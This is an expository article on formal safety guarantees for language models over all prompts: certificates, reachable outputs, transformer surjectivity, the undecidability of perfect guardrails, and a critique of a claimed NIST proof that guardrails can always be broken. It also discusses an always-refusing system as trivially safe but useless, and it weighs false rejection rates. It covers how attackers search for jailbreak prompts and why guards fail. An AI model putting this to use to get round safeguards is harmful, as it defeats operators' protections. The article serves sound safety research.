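# Formal guarantees on language model behaviour over all possible prompts

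## What a guarantee over all prompts has to state

Developers train large language models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime, but the training only makes harmful answers rarer, and people keep finding prompts that get past it. A formal guarantee would be stronger, because it is a proven mathematical statement that a system's behaviour stays within a stated bound for every input in a stated set. Researchers call such a statement a certificate, and the most ambitious certificates cover every possible prompt.

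Current practice relies on testing. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a survey of research priorities in AI safety, treats red-teaming (a deliberate search for prompts that cause harmful outputs) as a pillar of risk assessment. It concludes that quantitative proof techniques cannot yet give strong assurance about the most capable systems. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, but its search could have missed one.

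### From prompt to output

Language models work on tokens, which are fragments of text such as a short word, part of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. The fixed list of tokens that a model can handle is its vocabulary, V. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, and the model assigns every token in V a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end or the answer reaches a length limit.

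The probability of a whole output is therefore a product. For a model M, a prompt x and an output y made of the tokens y₁, …, yₙ,

$$M(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} M(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

In the example, "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. These products shrink quickly as the output gets longer. An output of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. The exact wording of any long answer is therefore improbable, even when the model is very likely to give some answer with that content.

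With greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always leads to the same output. With sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes those probabilities more or less even. In the textbook example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95.

A guarantee applies to a model together with its decoding settings, which affect what can be guaranteed. Under greedy decoding, a prompt either leads to a harmful output or does not. Under plain sampling, every token has a positive probability, because the model computes probabilities with the exponential function, which is never zero. Every string up to the length limit therefore has a positive probability after every prompt. "The model never outputs y" is false for each such string y, and only "the model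 outputs y with probability at most ε" can be true. A system can still reach zero probability if something outside the model removes tokens before the draw or blocks finished answers. Temperature also matters: *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) reports no harmful answers among those sampled for a single prompt at temperature 0.7, and four at temperature 1.0.

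### How many prompts there are

The prompt space, written V*, is the set of all finite token strings over the vocabulary. The set is infinite because there is no longest string, but it is countable because its members can be listed in order of length. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) uses the same set for outputs and defines a language model as a probability distribution over it.

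A real model reads only strings up to its context length. The V4 models of the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a context length of one million. Take prompts of just 20 tokens, roughly a sentence. Their number is

$$128{,}000^{20} = 10^{20 \times 5.107} \approx 10^{102}.$$

A machine that had tested a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang would by now have covered fewer than one in 10^72 of these prompts. At the full million tokens, the number of possible prompts has more than five million digits. Most of them are gibberish, but a guarantee must still cover them because the model computes output probabilities for gibberish prompts just as it does for sentences.

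A guarantee over all prompts can cover either the infinite set V* or the set of strings that fit into a context window, which is finite but too large to test exhaustively. Nazeri and colleagues define a model on strings of exactly the context length, padded where necessary, while *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) lets the prompt be any member of V*. A bound that holds on all of V* also holds on every context window. An impossibility result for V* may not apply to a given model, because the bad prompt it proves to exist may be longer than the model can read. On the finite set, testing every prompt would in principle settle any question about a greedy model, but it would take too much computation.

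### Four claims that share a name

Let F be the forbidden set, the set of outputs that a guarantee should exclude, and let

$$h(x) = \sum_{y \in F} M(y \mid x)$$

be the probability that the answer to prompt x falls in F. Researchers use "guarantee" for at least four different claims about h.

| Claim | Statement |
|---|---|
| Every-prompt claim | $\forall x \in V^*:\ h(x) \le \varepsilon$ |
| Edit claim, around a given prompt $x_0$ | $\forall x \in V^* \text{ with } d(x, x_0) \le r:\ h(x) \le \varepsilon$ |
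| Distribution claim, for prompts drawn from $D$ | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[h(x)] \le \varepsilon$ |
| Fixed-prompt claim | $h(x_0) \le \varepsilon$ |

Here d(x, x₀) is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn x₀ into x, and r is the certified radius. The distribution claim is about an average over prompts drawn at random from D. It usually comes with a confidence level, because researchers infer it from a finite sample.

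All four have been studied. Emde and colleagues prove bounds that hold for every prompt, which they call domain certification, but they bound each forbidden string separately, not F as a whole. Randomized smoothing, which averages a system's behaviour over randomly altered copies of the prompt, produces edit claims. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language model systems, derives its bounds from randomly sampled prompts. Nazeri and colleagues work with one fixed prompt, where the only randomness is in the model's sampling.

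The every-prompt claim implies the other three with the same ε. The edit claim implies the fixed-prompt claim for x₀, since x₀ is zero edits away from itself, and it becomes the every-prompt claim if r has no limit. For small r, the edit claim covers a very small fraction of prompts. Replacing up to two tokens of a 20-token prompt gives about 3 × 10^12 variants. That is too many to test one by one, so a proof is useful, but they make up only about one in 10^90 of the prompts of that length. A paraphrase that changes most of the words lies outside the radius.

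The distribution claim is harder to place. It implies the edit claim for no prompt in general, because an average can hide a few terrible prompts among many good ones. Suppose D gives the prompt x₀ the probability D(x₀). Then all that follows from the average is

$$h(x_0) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{D(x_0)}.$$

With 50 equally likely prompts and ε = 0.01, any one of them could still lead to a harmful answer half the time. If D is uniform over all 20-token prompts, the right-hand side is many orders of magnitude larger than 1, so the inequality excludes nothing. Conversely, the edit claim implies the distribution claim only if D never produces a prompt outside the radius. The fixed-prompt claim implies nothing about any other prompt.

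These gaps matter when there is an attacker, because an attacker does not draw prompts from D. He looks for the worst prompt and tries again if it fails. The every-prompt claim still holds against him, but the total risk it allows grows with each attempt. Over N attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^N, even if he chooses each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. For ε = 0.001 and a thousand attempts, this bound is about 63%.

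### Soundness, vacuity and the threat model

A bound is sound if a proof shows that it lies on the correct side of the true value. An estimate from tests may be closer to the true value, but it can fall on either side. Nazeri and colleagues mainly compute sound lower bounds on h(x₀), which can establish that a system is dangerous. Establishing that it is safe requires an upper bound. If a bound is computed from random samples, it is sound only at a stated confidence level. At 99% confidence, the procedure that produces the bounds errs in at most 1% of repetitions.

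Soundness is also relative to the judge, which is the person, rule or classifier that decides whether an output is harmful. Nazeri and colleagues allow the judge to be a list of banned tokens, a neural network or a human moderator, and their proof holds for any of them. If a classifier labels a harmful answer harmless, that answer also counts as harmless in the certificate, which is still correct about the classifier's labels.

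A sound bound can be vacuous, meaning that it excludes nothing. For example, "the probability of harm is at most 1" is true of every system. *Lumos* bounds the probability of a safe response, using 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks for each prompt, and some of its bounds are vacuous. For one prompt to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, the bounds are 0.5998 and 1.0000. The upper bound is vacuous, but the lower bound means that responses are safe at least about 60% of the time under that distribution of jailbreaks. For another prompt, to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the bounds are 0.0000 and 0.2087. Here the lower bound is vacuous, and the upper bound certifies a failure, since responses are safe at most 21% of the time.

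A bound that is not strictly vacuous may still be too weak for its purpose. Emde and colleagues consider a service that handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one unwanted answer a year, and they estimate that it needs an ε of about 10^-9. If all 10 requests a second came from attackers, a bound of 0.01 would allow a harmful answer every ten seconds on average.

A guarantee also has to state its threat model, the set of inputs or changes it assumes an attacker can make. This set is all of V* in the every-prompt claim and the strings within r edits in the edit claim, which therefore has to define an edit. Changing one character is a smaller edit than replacing a whole token, and a proof for replacements may not cover insertions. The threat model also has to specify which part of the text the attacker controls. Chat services place a system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions,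 before the user's text, as Jurafsky and Martin describe. A proof may assume that these instructions stay intact. The every-prompt claim doesn't need this assumption if x stands for everything the model reads.

An attacker may alter the training data instead of the prompt. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify models against an attacker who changes up to a set number of training examples and knows the model's architecture, data and training settings. They distinguish stability, under which no token of the output changes, from validity, under which a specified harmful output does not appear. In their example of cleaning advice, what matters is whether the answer recommends a dangerous mixture of chemicals, not whether its first word changes. The same distinction applies to prompts, where stability is often the wrong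 requirement because a small edit can turn one question into another that deserves a different answer.

### The model that always refuses

A program that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" is useless, but it can have the best possible certificate. If F does not contain that sentence, then h(x) = 0 for every x in V*, so the program satisfies the every-prompt claim with ε = 0.

Less extreme versions of the trick also work. A program can wrap any model, however dangerous, and pass on its answer with probability q, refusing otherwise. Then h(x) ≤ q for every prompt, so any ε can be achieved by answering only a share ε of all requests. The service that needs 10^-9 would answer one request in a billion. A certified system is interesting only to the extent that it improves on this trade-off between ε and the share of requests answered.

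A safety guarantee therefore needs a second number beside it, such as the false rejection rate, which is the share of acceptable outputs that the certified system refuses to give. For Emde and colleagues, whose system may abstain, a good certificate has bounds that are small for forbidden outputs but large for permitted ones, so that the guarantee does not block ordinary answers. Developers who only test their models face the same problem. In July 2026 Anthropic reported both how often Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refused benign ones. A model can do well on one measure and less well on the other. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic assessed in September, rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

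The second number does not have to hold for every prompt. We want a bound without exceptions because attackers pick the worst prompt available. Ordinary users don't, so an average over a sample of their requests is a fair measure of how much less useful a certificate makes the model for them. The average depends on whose requests are in the sample. A filter that rejects 1% of acceptable answers overall might reject most of the answers that a toxicologist needs.

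## Which outputs some prompt can bring about

A model that samples its tokens gives every string a positive probability after every prompt, so it is more useful to ask whether some prompt can make a given output likely, or produce it under greedy decoding. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) borrows a term from control theory and calls an output reachable if some prompt steers the model to it. If a model's harmful outputs were all unreachable, its developers would have a guarantee over all prompts without adding anything.

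### A model with a bad component

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave an early negative answer. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on a behaviour such as politeness, and ask how far a prompt can lower the average score of the model's next sentence. They call this framework Behaviour Expectation Bounds. It treats the model as a mixture,

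$$P(s) = \alpha\, P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)\, P_+(s),$$

where P(s) is the probability of the text s when there is no prompt, P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad one. It is as if someone had tossed a biased coin before the first word to decide which of two authors would write the whole text.

A prompt is then evidence about which author is at work. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad component after a prompt s are

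$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

A prompt that is much more probable under P₋ than under P₊ can therefore outweigh a tiny α. To ensure that such prompts exist, Wolf and colleagues assume that the components are distinguishable. When P₋ generates a text sentence by sentence, the log ratio of the next sentence's probability under P₋ to that under P₊ must exceed some β > 0 on average, however much text came before. The log ratio for n sentences then exceeds βn on average, so at least one text of n sentences has a ratio above e^(βn). With such prompts, the odds start at a value set by α and grow exponentially with prompt length.

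The theorem needs one more condition, which is that the average score of the bad component is at most some γ < 0 after every prompt. Then for any η > 0 there is a prompt of

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\eta} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences that brings the average score of the whole model below γ + η.

For Meta's Llama models and behaviours such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. The values least favourable to an attacker are ln(1/α) = 30 and β = 5, which give the bad component a weight of about 10^-13. With η = 0.01, the formula gives (30 + 4.6 + 1.4)/5 = 7.2, which rounds up to eight sentences. Making α another million times smaller would add only about three more sentences. If β is 20 instead of 5, with the original α, two sentences are enough.

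Some common precautions lengthen the prompt an attacker needs without changing the conclusion. If the operator samples k answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs (ln k)/β more sentences, which is 1.4 for a thousand answers at β = 5. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, a system prompt that asks for good behaviour adds to the required length in proportion to its own length. Training on human feedback may even help the attacker in one respect, since Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times as large in a chat model after this training as before it. They conjecture that such training lowers α but makes the bad component easier to single out.

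Any probability distribution can be split into a mixture of two, so assuming a mixture is not restrictive by itself. The restrictive assumption is that one part stays bad after every prompt and keeps a fixed weight α in texts of every length. Suppose a model ignores everything before the current sentence and misbehaves in 1% of sentences. The probability of n bad sentences in a row is 0.01^n, which eventually falls below any fixed positive α, so the model has no component of the required kind, and no prompt can raise its rate of misbehaviour above 1%. A small positive probability of bad behaviour is therefore not enough for the theorem to apply.

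Real models' outputs depend on earlier text, which makes the picture more plausible for them. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used Llama 2 13B chat in place of the good component and a copy they had fine-tuned to behave badly in place of the bad one. The fitted curves predicted that the chat model would start behaving badly after about three sentences, which was close to what the researchers observed. They leave open whether real models decompose into two such components, and their scores cover only the next sentence, not a long answer.

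### Prompts as programs

A different line of work treats the prompt as a program. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that there is a single fixed transformer (the type of neural network behind most large language models) that a prompt can make compute any function a computer can. For each such function, one prompt works for every input.

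The proof constructs this transformer. Qiu and colleagues first define a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones and seven kinds of instruction, such as moving along a tape, writing a digit, or jumping to another instruction if the current digit is 1. The machine can compute everything that a Turing machine can. The prompt lists the machine's instructions, and the transformer's weights make it execute them one at a time and write a record of each step into its output. A separate routine then extracts the answer from that output. A computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine takes on the order of t log t steps in this construction.

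The theorem is about one purpose-built transformer. Its attention selects the single best match, or averages tied matches, whereas ordinary transformers use a smooth weighting. Its arithmetic is exact, and its output can be as long as the computation requires. The theorem does not imply that a model trained on human text has the same property.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) showed universality for a trained model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) showed it for another, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. The later proof uses a Lag system, a machine that repeatedly reads the first two symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols at the end, and moves one place forward. One such system, with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules,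 can simulate any computer program. Lewandowski and colleagues found a system prompt that makes Llama apply all 1,857 rules correctly when decoding greedily. At each step the model reads only the system prompt and two symbols, so these 1,857 checks cover computations of any length.

Universality matters less for safety than it may seem. The simulated program produces its result in an artificial code that someone must translate back, and whoever wrote the program already had to know how to compute the result. Networks with random weights are also universal, given a suitable code for the symbols, so universality cannot be used to tell whether safety training worked. Its main consequence is that no algorithm can answer in advance every question about how such a system will behave.

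### Every vector has an input

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove a result about whether transformers, the architecture of ordinary language models, are surjective regardless of how developers train them. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it.

A transformer first turns each token into a vector of d numbers, called its embedding. It then passes the vectors through a series of blocks, and the vector at the last position determines the probabilities of the next token. Most modern transformers use pre-layer normalization. Each step in a block rescales its input x to a limited size, applies some function f to the rescaled copy, and adds the result to the original x:

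$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

The rescaled copy LN(x) stays within a fixed ball. A continuous f is bounded on that ball, so the added term f(LN(x)) never exceeds some size M, while x can be as large as we like. In one dimension, this is enough to show that g reaches any target y. For a very large positive x, g(x) lies above y, and for a very large negative x, it lies below. Since g is continuous, it must equal y somewhere in between.

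In d dimensions, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a ball into itself leaves some point unmoved. They fix a target y and define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). The length of F(x) is at most ‖y‖ + M, so F maps the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1 into itself. Some point x* therefore satisfies x* = y − f(LN(x*)), which rearranges to g(x*) = y. The same argument works for a whole sequence of vectors. Since a composition of surjective functions is surjective, the result extends to the full stack of blocks.

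The proof assumes little about f beyond continuity. Training changes f but cannot make it discontinuous, so safety training cannot remove any vector from the range. In the paper's terminology, an architecture is "almost always" surjective if it is surjective for all weights except a set of measure zero. The result depends on the wrapper, since standard attention without it is not almost always surjective, and neither are simple two-layer networks.

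Greedy decoding picks a token if the final vector points far enough in the direction of that token's output vector, provided the output vector has a larger inner product with itself than with any other token's vector. A token whose vector is a weighted average of the others cannot meet this condition. Its score never exceeds the highest of theirs, so no input can make it the clear first choice.

Jiang and Haghtalab tested the idea on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They looked for input vectors that would make it output each of 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which it could not have seen in training, and each of 25 strings of random words. They found vectors for all 45, at about ten seconds per token.

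However, they could freely choose an input vector for every output token, which a chat user cannot do. Users supply tokens, each with a fixed embedding, and the model then generates the answer step by step from its own earlier output. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems do not directly apply to such prompt attacks. They also prove that surjectivity fails if the model's output vector becomes its next input. Each pass through the network changes a vector by at most a fixed amount C, so the second output vector must lie within C of the first. This rules out some pairs of vectors, but not necessarily any pair of words.

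They conclude that safety training alone is not a sufficient defence. Their theorem concerns the network by itself, and a system that can also reject finished answers may have bounds that hold for every prompt.

For text prompts we have experiments but no theorem. Bhargava and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most likely to come next. Across three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, they could reach the passage's actual next token at least 97% of the time, and the 75 tokens the model had ranked highest at least 85% of the time. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer, so a low probability after one prompt is poor evidence that an output is unreachable. These rates are lower bounds, since the search may miss prompts that work, and they apply to single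 tokens rather than whole answers.

### Counting the reachable outputs

Other results limit what a prompt can bring about. Bhargava and colleagues derived a limit on how much a prompt can change the output of a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. *When control meets large language models* (2026) points out that this limit loosens in proportion to the number of prompt tokens. Using a counting argument, *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) finds the same linear growth for whole transformers.

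Computers round numbers. Suppose that every coordinate of an embedding lies between −r and r, and that the model cannot distinguish values less than ε apart (here ε is a rounding width, not a probability). Each coordinate then has at most 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values. A prompt of m vectors has dm coordinates, and greedy decoding turns each distinguishable prompt into one output. The number of reachable outputs is therefore at most

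$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}.$$

There are |V|^n strings of n tokens. Some of them must be unreachable once

$$n > m\,d\,\frac{\ln(1+2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln |V|}.$$

The threshold output length grows linearly with the length of the prompt. Each output token beyond it shrinks the bound on the share of outputs that prompts can reach by a factor of |V|.

The bound holds even for soft prompts, which are sequences of arbitrary vectors that need not correspond to any tokens. For ordinary text, a cruder count gives a much stronger bound. A vocabulary of |V| tokens allows |V|^m prompts of m tokens, and greedy decoding gives each prompt one output, so these prompts can reach at most |V|^m outputs. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 20-token prompts can reach at most one in 10^408 of all 100-token strings. This holds for any deterministic program, whatever its architecture or precision.

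Meyer and colleagues tested their bound with soft prompts of one to five vectors. They froze a model's weights and searched for vectors that would make it generate a given string exactly, using 20 strings for each combination of prompt length and string length. The strings were either passages from books or random tokens. The success rate stayed high up to a certain string length and then dropped sharply. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the string length at which half of the searches succeeded grew almost perfectly linearly with the number of vectors.

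The measured thresholds for book text were well below the theoretical ones. The bound in the table comes from the formula, using the published values of d, |V| and r and a rounding width of 2^-10. The last column is the bound divided by the published ratio.

| Model | Bound: output tokens per prompt vector | Ratio of bound to measurement | Implied measurement: tokens per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
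| Pythia 1B | 2,234 | 7.8 | about 290 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1,974 | 14.3 | about 140 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 1,630 | 20.4 | about 80 |
| Gemma-3 270M | 513 | 11.5 | about 45 |

For all seven models with published ratios, the bound exceeded the measurement by a factor of 7.8 to 20.4. Better estimates of which embeddings the models use, and of how unevenly these divide among the tokens, reduced the factor to 4.6 to 10.8. Part of the remaining gap may come from searches that missed a suitable vector.

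All of this applies to prompts of a fixed length, and Meyer and colleagues need a further assumption to cover prompts of any length. They treat a prompt as a distribution of vectors and assume that the model cannot distinguish two distributions that are close enough together, even if the prompts are very long. They call this assumption non-trivial and offer a weaker one, that deleting or duplicating a small enough fraction of the tokens never changes the output. They give 0.001% as an example of a fraction for which this is trivially true. But in a prompt of a million tokens, that is ten tokens, which could be the user's whole question about a long document.

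Even if the first assumption holds, the resulting bound is too weak to be useful in practice. For Llama-3.2 1B, it excludes only strings whose length is a number with more than 10,000 digits. As evidence that the actual limit is lower, Meyer and colleagues fine-tuned models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and found that copying failed abruptly beyond some greater length. But the models may have failed to generalize from short training examples, and a different prompt might still produce the longer strings.

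Almost every string can be unreachable even though transformers are surjective, because the two results assume different settings. Jiang and Haghtalab allow real numbers of unlimited precision and choose one input vector for each output vector. Meyer and colleagues round the numbers and consider long outputs generated from a few input vectors, with the model taking its own output as input. After rounding, the model can no longer produce every real vector, but an attacker only needs it to produce the right tokens. With one input vector per output token, as in the GPT-2 experiment, the counting bound rules out no output, because it allows hundreds or thousands of tokens per vector.

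### Why unreachable strings give little protection

A counting argument shows that some strings are unreachable, but not which ones. Nearly all long token strings are gibberish, so the unreachable ones could all be gibberish too, with every harmful answer still reachable. The experiments support this possibility, since text from books stayed reachable at greater lengths than random strings with the same number of vectors.

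Harmful answers can also be short, and a dangerous set of instructions might take only 300 tokens. For Llama-3.2 1B, the bound rules out no output of that length, even for a soft prompt of one vector. The cruder bound, from counting text prompts, rules out nothing once the prompt is as long as the answer, and current models accept prompts of up to a million tokens.

Sampling weakens the protection further. Meyer and colleagues note that an unreachable string has a probability of at most 50% after any prompt. If its probability were higher, each of its tokens would also have a probability above 50% given the tokens before it, because a product of probabilities is never larger than any of its factors. Greedy decoding would then produce the string. This argument doesn't give a tighter bound. If the probability is 50%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting the string at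 least once, while the service in the earlier example needed a bound of about 10^-9.

Besides, the 50% limit applies to one exact wording, and an attacker rarely cares which wording the model produces. Suppose the forbidden set F contains a million versions of the same instructions, each with a probability just under one in a million after some prompt x. Then the total probability h(x) can be 0.99 even if greedy decoding never produces any of them after any prompt.

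## What no guard can decide or compute

Because some prompts produce harmful answers, operators usually place a guard alongside the model, a program that checks a prompt or an output and either blocks it or lets it pass. A guard that blocked every member of the forbidden set F would establish the every-prompt claim with ε = 0. A guard could do this by blocking everything, so the useful question is whether it can block all of F and nothing else. Several impossibility theorems address guards, and they differ greatly in what they rule out.

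### When an error-free guard exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give an exact condition. They treat a language model as a program that turns a prompt and a random seed into an output, and they call the model full if every finite string is the output for some prompt and some seed. A model that samples from its whole vocabulary would be full if its answers had no length limit. A set of strings is decidable if some algorithm takes any string, always finishes, and correctly answers whether the string belongs to the set. For a full model, the theorem has two parts:

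- A guard that makes no mistakes exists if and only if F is decidable.
- If F is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings.

One direction of the first part is immediate, because an algorithm that decides F can serve as the guard. For the other direction, suppose we have an error-free guard and want to know whether a string w belongs to F. The guard may look at the prompt as well as the output, so we first need a prompt that can lead to w. We list all pairs of prompt and seed and run the model on each in turn until it produces w. This search always ends because the model is full. We then give the guard w and the prompt we found, and its answer is correct by assumption. The search and the guard together therefore decide F.

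For the second part, suppose this procedure gives the wrong answer for only finitely many strings. A program could then decide F by checking a finite table of those strings before running the guard. Decidability requires only that such a program exist, not that anyone know what is in the table. So if F is undecidable, the procedure is wrong on infinitely many strings. A guard that lets no forbidden output through must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones, and a guard that never blocks a permitted output must let infinitely many forbidden ones through.

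The proof holds however the guard works, whether it is a set of rules, a classifier or another language model. Randomness doesn't help, since for an undecidable F every randomised guard is wrong with probability at least one half on some output. Developers can't always avoid the problem by building a model that needs no guard. If no program can list the permitted strings, a model that emits only permitted strings must leave out infinitely many of them.

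Amer and colleagues also prove that if F is infinite, no algorithm can tell from the code of an arbitrary guard whether it blocks everything in F, even when F is decidable. The proof uses the halting problem: no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes. For any program e, we can write a guard that lets a string of length n pass only if e finishes within n steps. This guard blocks everything if e runs forever. If e finishes, the guard passes every string beyond a certain length, including some in F because F is infinite. An algorithm that could always distinguish these two cases would therefore solve the halting problem. It is still possible to prove that particular guards block everything in F, and the proof is very short for a guard that blocks every string.

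### Phrasings and programs

How much the theorem matters depends on the policy. Suppose F is the set of all outputs that contain a phrase from a banned list. A machine can read the output once from left to right, taking one step per symbol, and classify it correctly every time. The list can include some context, such as a word that is banned unless a certain other word follows it. F is therefore decidable, and the machine is an error-free guard that needs little compute.

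Suppose that the outputs are computer programs and that F contains those that would perform some harmful action when run. Take any program e and write a new program that first simulates e, without performing any of its actions, and then performs the harmful action. The new program is harmful exactly if e halts. A guard that always classified such programs correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, so F is undecidable.

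Rice's theorem (1953) generalizes this argument. If a property depends only on what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide which programs have it. Rice judged programs by the results they return. Amer and colleagues restate the theorem for sequences of actions, because a program can do harm without ever returning a result. Running a harmful program for long enough reveals the harm, but no procedure can confirm the harmlessness of every harmless program.

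*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) derives a parallel result for a guardrail between an AI agent and the computer it uses: no algorithm blocks all dangerous programs and only those. A finite blacklist cannot even block all the dangerous ones, because there are infinitely many. Adding an instruction that does nothing always produces a new program with the same behaviour. A list of banned phrasings has a similar problem if it is meant to prevent a kind of behaviour. A guard can enforce the list without error and still not enforce the intended policy.

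A small change can make an undecidable policy decidable. "Performs a harmful action" is undecidable, but "performs a harmful action within a million steps on this input" is decidable because the guard can run the program for a million steps and check. A policy that forbids exactly the false sentences of ordinary arithmetic is undecidable, but it becomes decidable when restricted to sentences that use addition and no multiplication. Amer and colleagues also prove that it is undecidable whether a message will lead an idealized recipient to do harm. This recipient carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they stress that the result is not a theorem about persuading people.

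Certificates are relative to a judge, so choosing a classifier that always returns a verdict as the judge avoids undecidability. The set of outputs it labels harmful is then decidable, and the judge itself is the error-free guard. No theorem about guards measures how far the judge's labels differ from what people meant by harmful.

### What infinitely many errors leave open

The theorem counts strings without weighting them by how often they occur, so a guard could err on infinitely many strings that have a total probability of one in a trillion. For every policy and every probability distribution over outputs, some guard lets nothing forbidden through and rarely blocks anything permitted. For any tolerance δ > 0, there is a finite set of strings with total probability above 1 − δ. A guard that passes only the permitted strings in this set blocks a permitted output with probability below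 δ. If the policy is undecidable, however, no single algorithm can construct such a guard from every finite set, because applying it to a set with one string would reveal whether that string is permitted.

Amer and colleagues therefore do not claim a lower bound on average error. They recommend that a rule prohibiting outputs based on their meaning or effect should specify a tolerated error rate, a distribution of use and an adversary.

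The theorem also doesn't apply to models whose outputs have a maximum length. Such a model has finitely many possible outputs, so F is finite for practical purposes, and a lookup table with the right verdict for each output is an error-free guard. Again, the table exists, but if the policy is undecidable, no algorithm can take a length limit n and return a program that decides the policy for strings up to that length. Such an algorithm would make the policy decidable, since we could set n to the length of any string we wanted to check.

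Undecidability doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A guard could use such proofs by accepting only programs that come with a proof of harmlessness. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends. If the proof system is sound and "harmless" has a correct formal definition, this guard would let no harmful program through, but it would also block harmless programs that arrive without a proof. A guard could also avoid prediction by watching a program's actions as it runs and stopping the harmful ones.

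### Vassilev's theorem

NIST, the US standards agency, announced a more sweeping result in June 2026. According to the release, NIST senior scientist Apostol Vassilev has proved that every finite set of guardrails can be defeated by some adversarial prompt. The trade press repeated this without qualification, for example in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), the paper behind the announcement, appeared in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May.

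In the preprint, Vassilev adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. He considers a policy Π and the set Γ of prompts that Π "deems unacceptable and blocks". A checker is a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof establishes it. The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement related to Γ for which the checker accepts no proof.

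The statement in the proof is "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt in Γ. Only finitely many programs have at most n bits, and each outputs at most one string. Vassilev argues that Γ is infinite, since one can always lengthen an unacceptable prompt with harmless text. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many x in Γ.

A program can search through all prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, in order of length. When it finds a prompt x and a proof that no program of n bits or fewer outputs x, it outputs that x and stops. Only the number n itself varies with n, and it takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long. If it ever stopped, it would have output x despite a valid proof that no program of a million bits or fewer does so. It therefore never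 stops, which means that the checker accepts no proof of any of these statements, even though infinitely many of them are true.

This argument is sound for a fixed checker and a set Γ that a program can list, but it is about how far one can compress a prompt. It doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The prompts whose complexity nobody can prove are members of Γ, so the policy already blocks them. The definition of Γ rules out any prompt that is unacceptable but gets through, which is what a jailbreak is. Before stating the theorem, Vassilev gives "x is an adversarial prompt" that Π deems unacceptable as an example of a statement to check. The proof uses a statement about program length instead, and nothing connects the two statements.

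Every step of the proof holds for a guard that blocks every prompt, where Γ is the set of all strings. The checker cannot establish the complexity of some strings, yet no attack succeeds, because no prompt reaches the model. A guard against a banned phrase is a less extreme example. It blocks infinitely many prompts, some with unprovable complexity, and never misses one that contains the phrase.

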